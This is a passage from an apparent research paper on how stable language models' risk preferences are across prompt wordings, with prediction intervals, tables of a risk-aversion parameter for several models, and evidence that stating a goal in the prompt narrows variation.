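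Training can carry over badly to new prompts for a similar reason. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wanted models to value a 50% chance of $100 at about $38. They compared models trained on menus of gambles with models that never saw the menus and were trained instead to match a written description of a cautious character. They then tested the models on prompts that placed the decision inside a longer task, required a command to another program instead of an answer, replaced numbers with words such as "likely", or let the model divide a budget freely.

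Across these changes, two Qwen models trained on menus made the intended choice in 46% to 57% of cases, against 90% and 95% for the best character-trained versions. Those best versions were picked from a set of twelve, which inflates their scores, and on two Gemma models the menu-trained versions did as well or better. When the prompt had no menu, menu-trained models often still answered in the format they had practised and staked the whole budget on the gamble. Buchanan and Foster tested their trained model only on portfolio menus, so it might fail in the same way.

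### The range to expect from a new prompt

Statistics can turn a set of tested prompts into a forecast for an untested one. Suppose that a researcher has measured a quantity under *k* prompts, with an average of b̄ and a standard deviation between prompts of *s*. If the new prompt comes from the same population as the tested ones, and the estimates follow a bell curve, its result should fall in this range 95% of the time:

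$$\bar b \;\pm\; t_{k-1}\; s\,\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{k}}$$

The factor t comes from a standard table and is larger when k is small, because s is then a rough estimate. The 1/k term allows for error in the average, and the 1 allows for the new prompt's difference from that average, which more testing does not remove.

The half-width of the range is 5.0 times *s* with three prompts, 3.0 times with five, 2.4 times with ten and 2.0 times with fifty. Neither *s* nor the range can be calculated from one prompt. The table applies the formula to Buchanan and Foster's risk-aversion parameter, β, under their three wordings.

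| Model | Average β | Spread between wordings | Range for a new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.0033 | 0.0003 | 0.0021 to 0.0046 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.0046 | 0.0003 | 0.0030 to 0.0062 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.0065 | 0.0014 | −0.0005 to 0.0135 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0067 | 0.0041 | −0.0137 to 0.0270 |

The standard error from Ministral's original prompt would give a range of only 0.0108 to 0.0120. The forecast for a new wording is more than thirty times as wide and includes negative values, which would mean the model is risk-seeking. For Gemma 4, the forecast is narrow but includes values on both sides of 0.0046, where the choice between the two portfolios in the running example switches. Even for this steady model, three prompts aren't enough to predict which portfolio it will recommend under a fourth.

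Testing more prompts would narrow Ministral's range only up to a point. If the spread across prompts stayed at 0.0041, ten prompts would give a range of about ±0.010 and fifty would give ±0.008. The average would become precise, but a bank that uses one prompt gets that prompt's value, which can differ from the average.

A preference for an option that is better in every respect generalises to new prompts much more easily, because the logit gap is large. The gap averaged 6.1 logits when one portfolio had both the higher return and the lower risk. Suppose that the gap varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 1.5 logits (an invented figure) and that a researcher has tested ten prompts. The range for a new prompt is then 6.1 ± 3.6, so the gap stays above 2.5 and the model picks the better portfolio at least 92% of the time at temperature 1. With the same spread and an average gap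 of 0.4, the range runs from −3.2 to 4.0, so a new prompt could produce a strong preference for either portfolio.

Counting successes gives much weaker assurance. If a model picks the better option under all three prompts tested, it could still fail on up to 63% of prompts, at the 95% confidence level. Ten successes out of ten lower that limit to 26%, and lowering it to 5% takes 59 successes out of 59. The better option must also be easy to recognise. Claude Sonnet 3.5 often missed the cheapest of eight otherwise identical listings, and many of the models that were offered the St. Petersburg game bid more for a version that could never pay more.

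All these ranges are reliable only if the prompts in use resemble the ones tested. If a model was tested on three short questions but in use reads a forty-page conversation before answering, the true range is probably wider.

### Prompts that state a goal

The range could also be narrower in use. Laboratory prompts often leave out whose money it is and what it is for, so the model has to fill in these details, and small cues can change how it does so. A company's prompt usually states what the company wants. Telling shopping models that the customer was price sensitive, for example, removed most of the advantage of a top-row position.

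Mikaelson and colleagues' results support this argument. When a prompt did not specify the consequences of a bad outcome beyond, for example, lower revenue, changing the wording moved a model's switching point by 15% to 24% of the distance between the worst and best payoffs. When the prompt stated a consequence, such as a bridge closing or a regulator seizing a bank, the switching point moved by only 1% to 6%. They tested only three scenarios of each kind, but the difference is large.

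Models also follow stated priorities fairly well. Abels and colleagues wrote 24 personas that gave different weight to money, equality and the environment. The weights they inferred from the models' choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.83 in one-off choices and 0.87 to 0.92 in games. Models followed extreme instructions most closely and distinguished poorly between intermediate ones. In the games, personas meant to put a third or a half of their weight on money ended up at 0.47 and 0.48. Even a persona told to care only about the environment gave it a weight of 0.99 in one game and 0.42 in another.

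In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), models setting the minimum price for an auction chose very similar prices when they received the same instruction about risk. This does not show whether "avoid risk" and "be careful with the seller's money" would lead to the same price. Abels and colleagues likewise used a single wording for each persona.

A more precise goal may narrow the range further. Dhoot and colleagues gave their models a persona that included the exact utility function to follow, and all four models complied readily when the persona was in the system prompt. A bank could do the same by stating how much return a client would give up to avoid a given loss. To measure how much this helps, it could word the goal in ten ways and compare the spread in the model's choices with the spread across ten prompts that state no goal. If stating the goal cut Ministral's spread from 0.0041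 to 0.001 and left its average unchanged, the range for a new prompt would be about 0.0043 to 0.0091. That range would rule out a taste for risk but would not settle the choice between the two example portfolios. The bank would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the system prompt or the provider changed the model.
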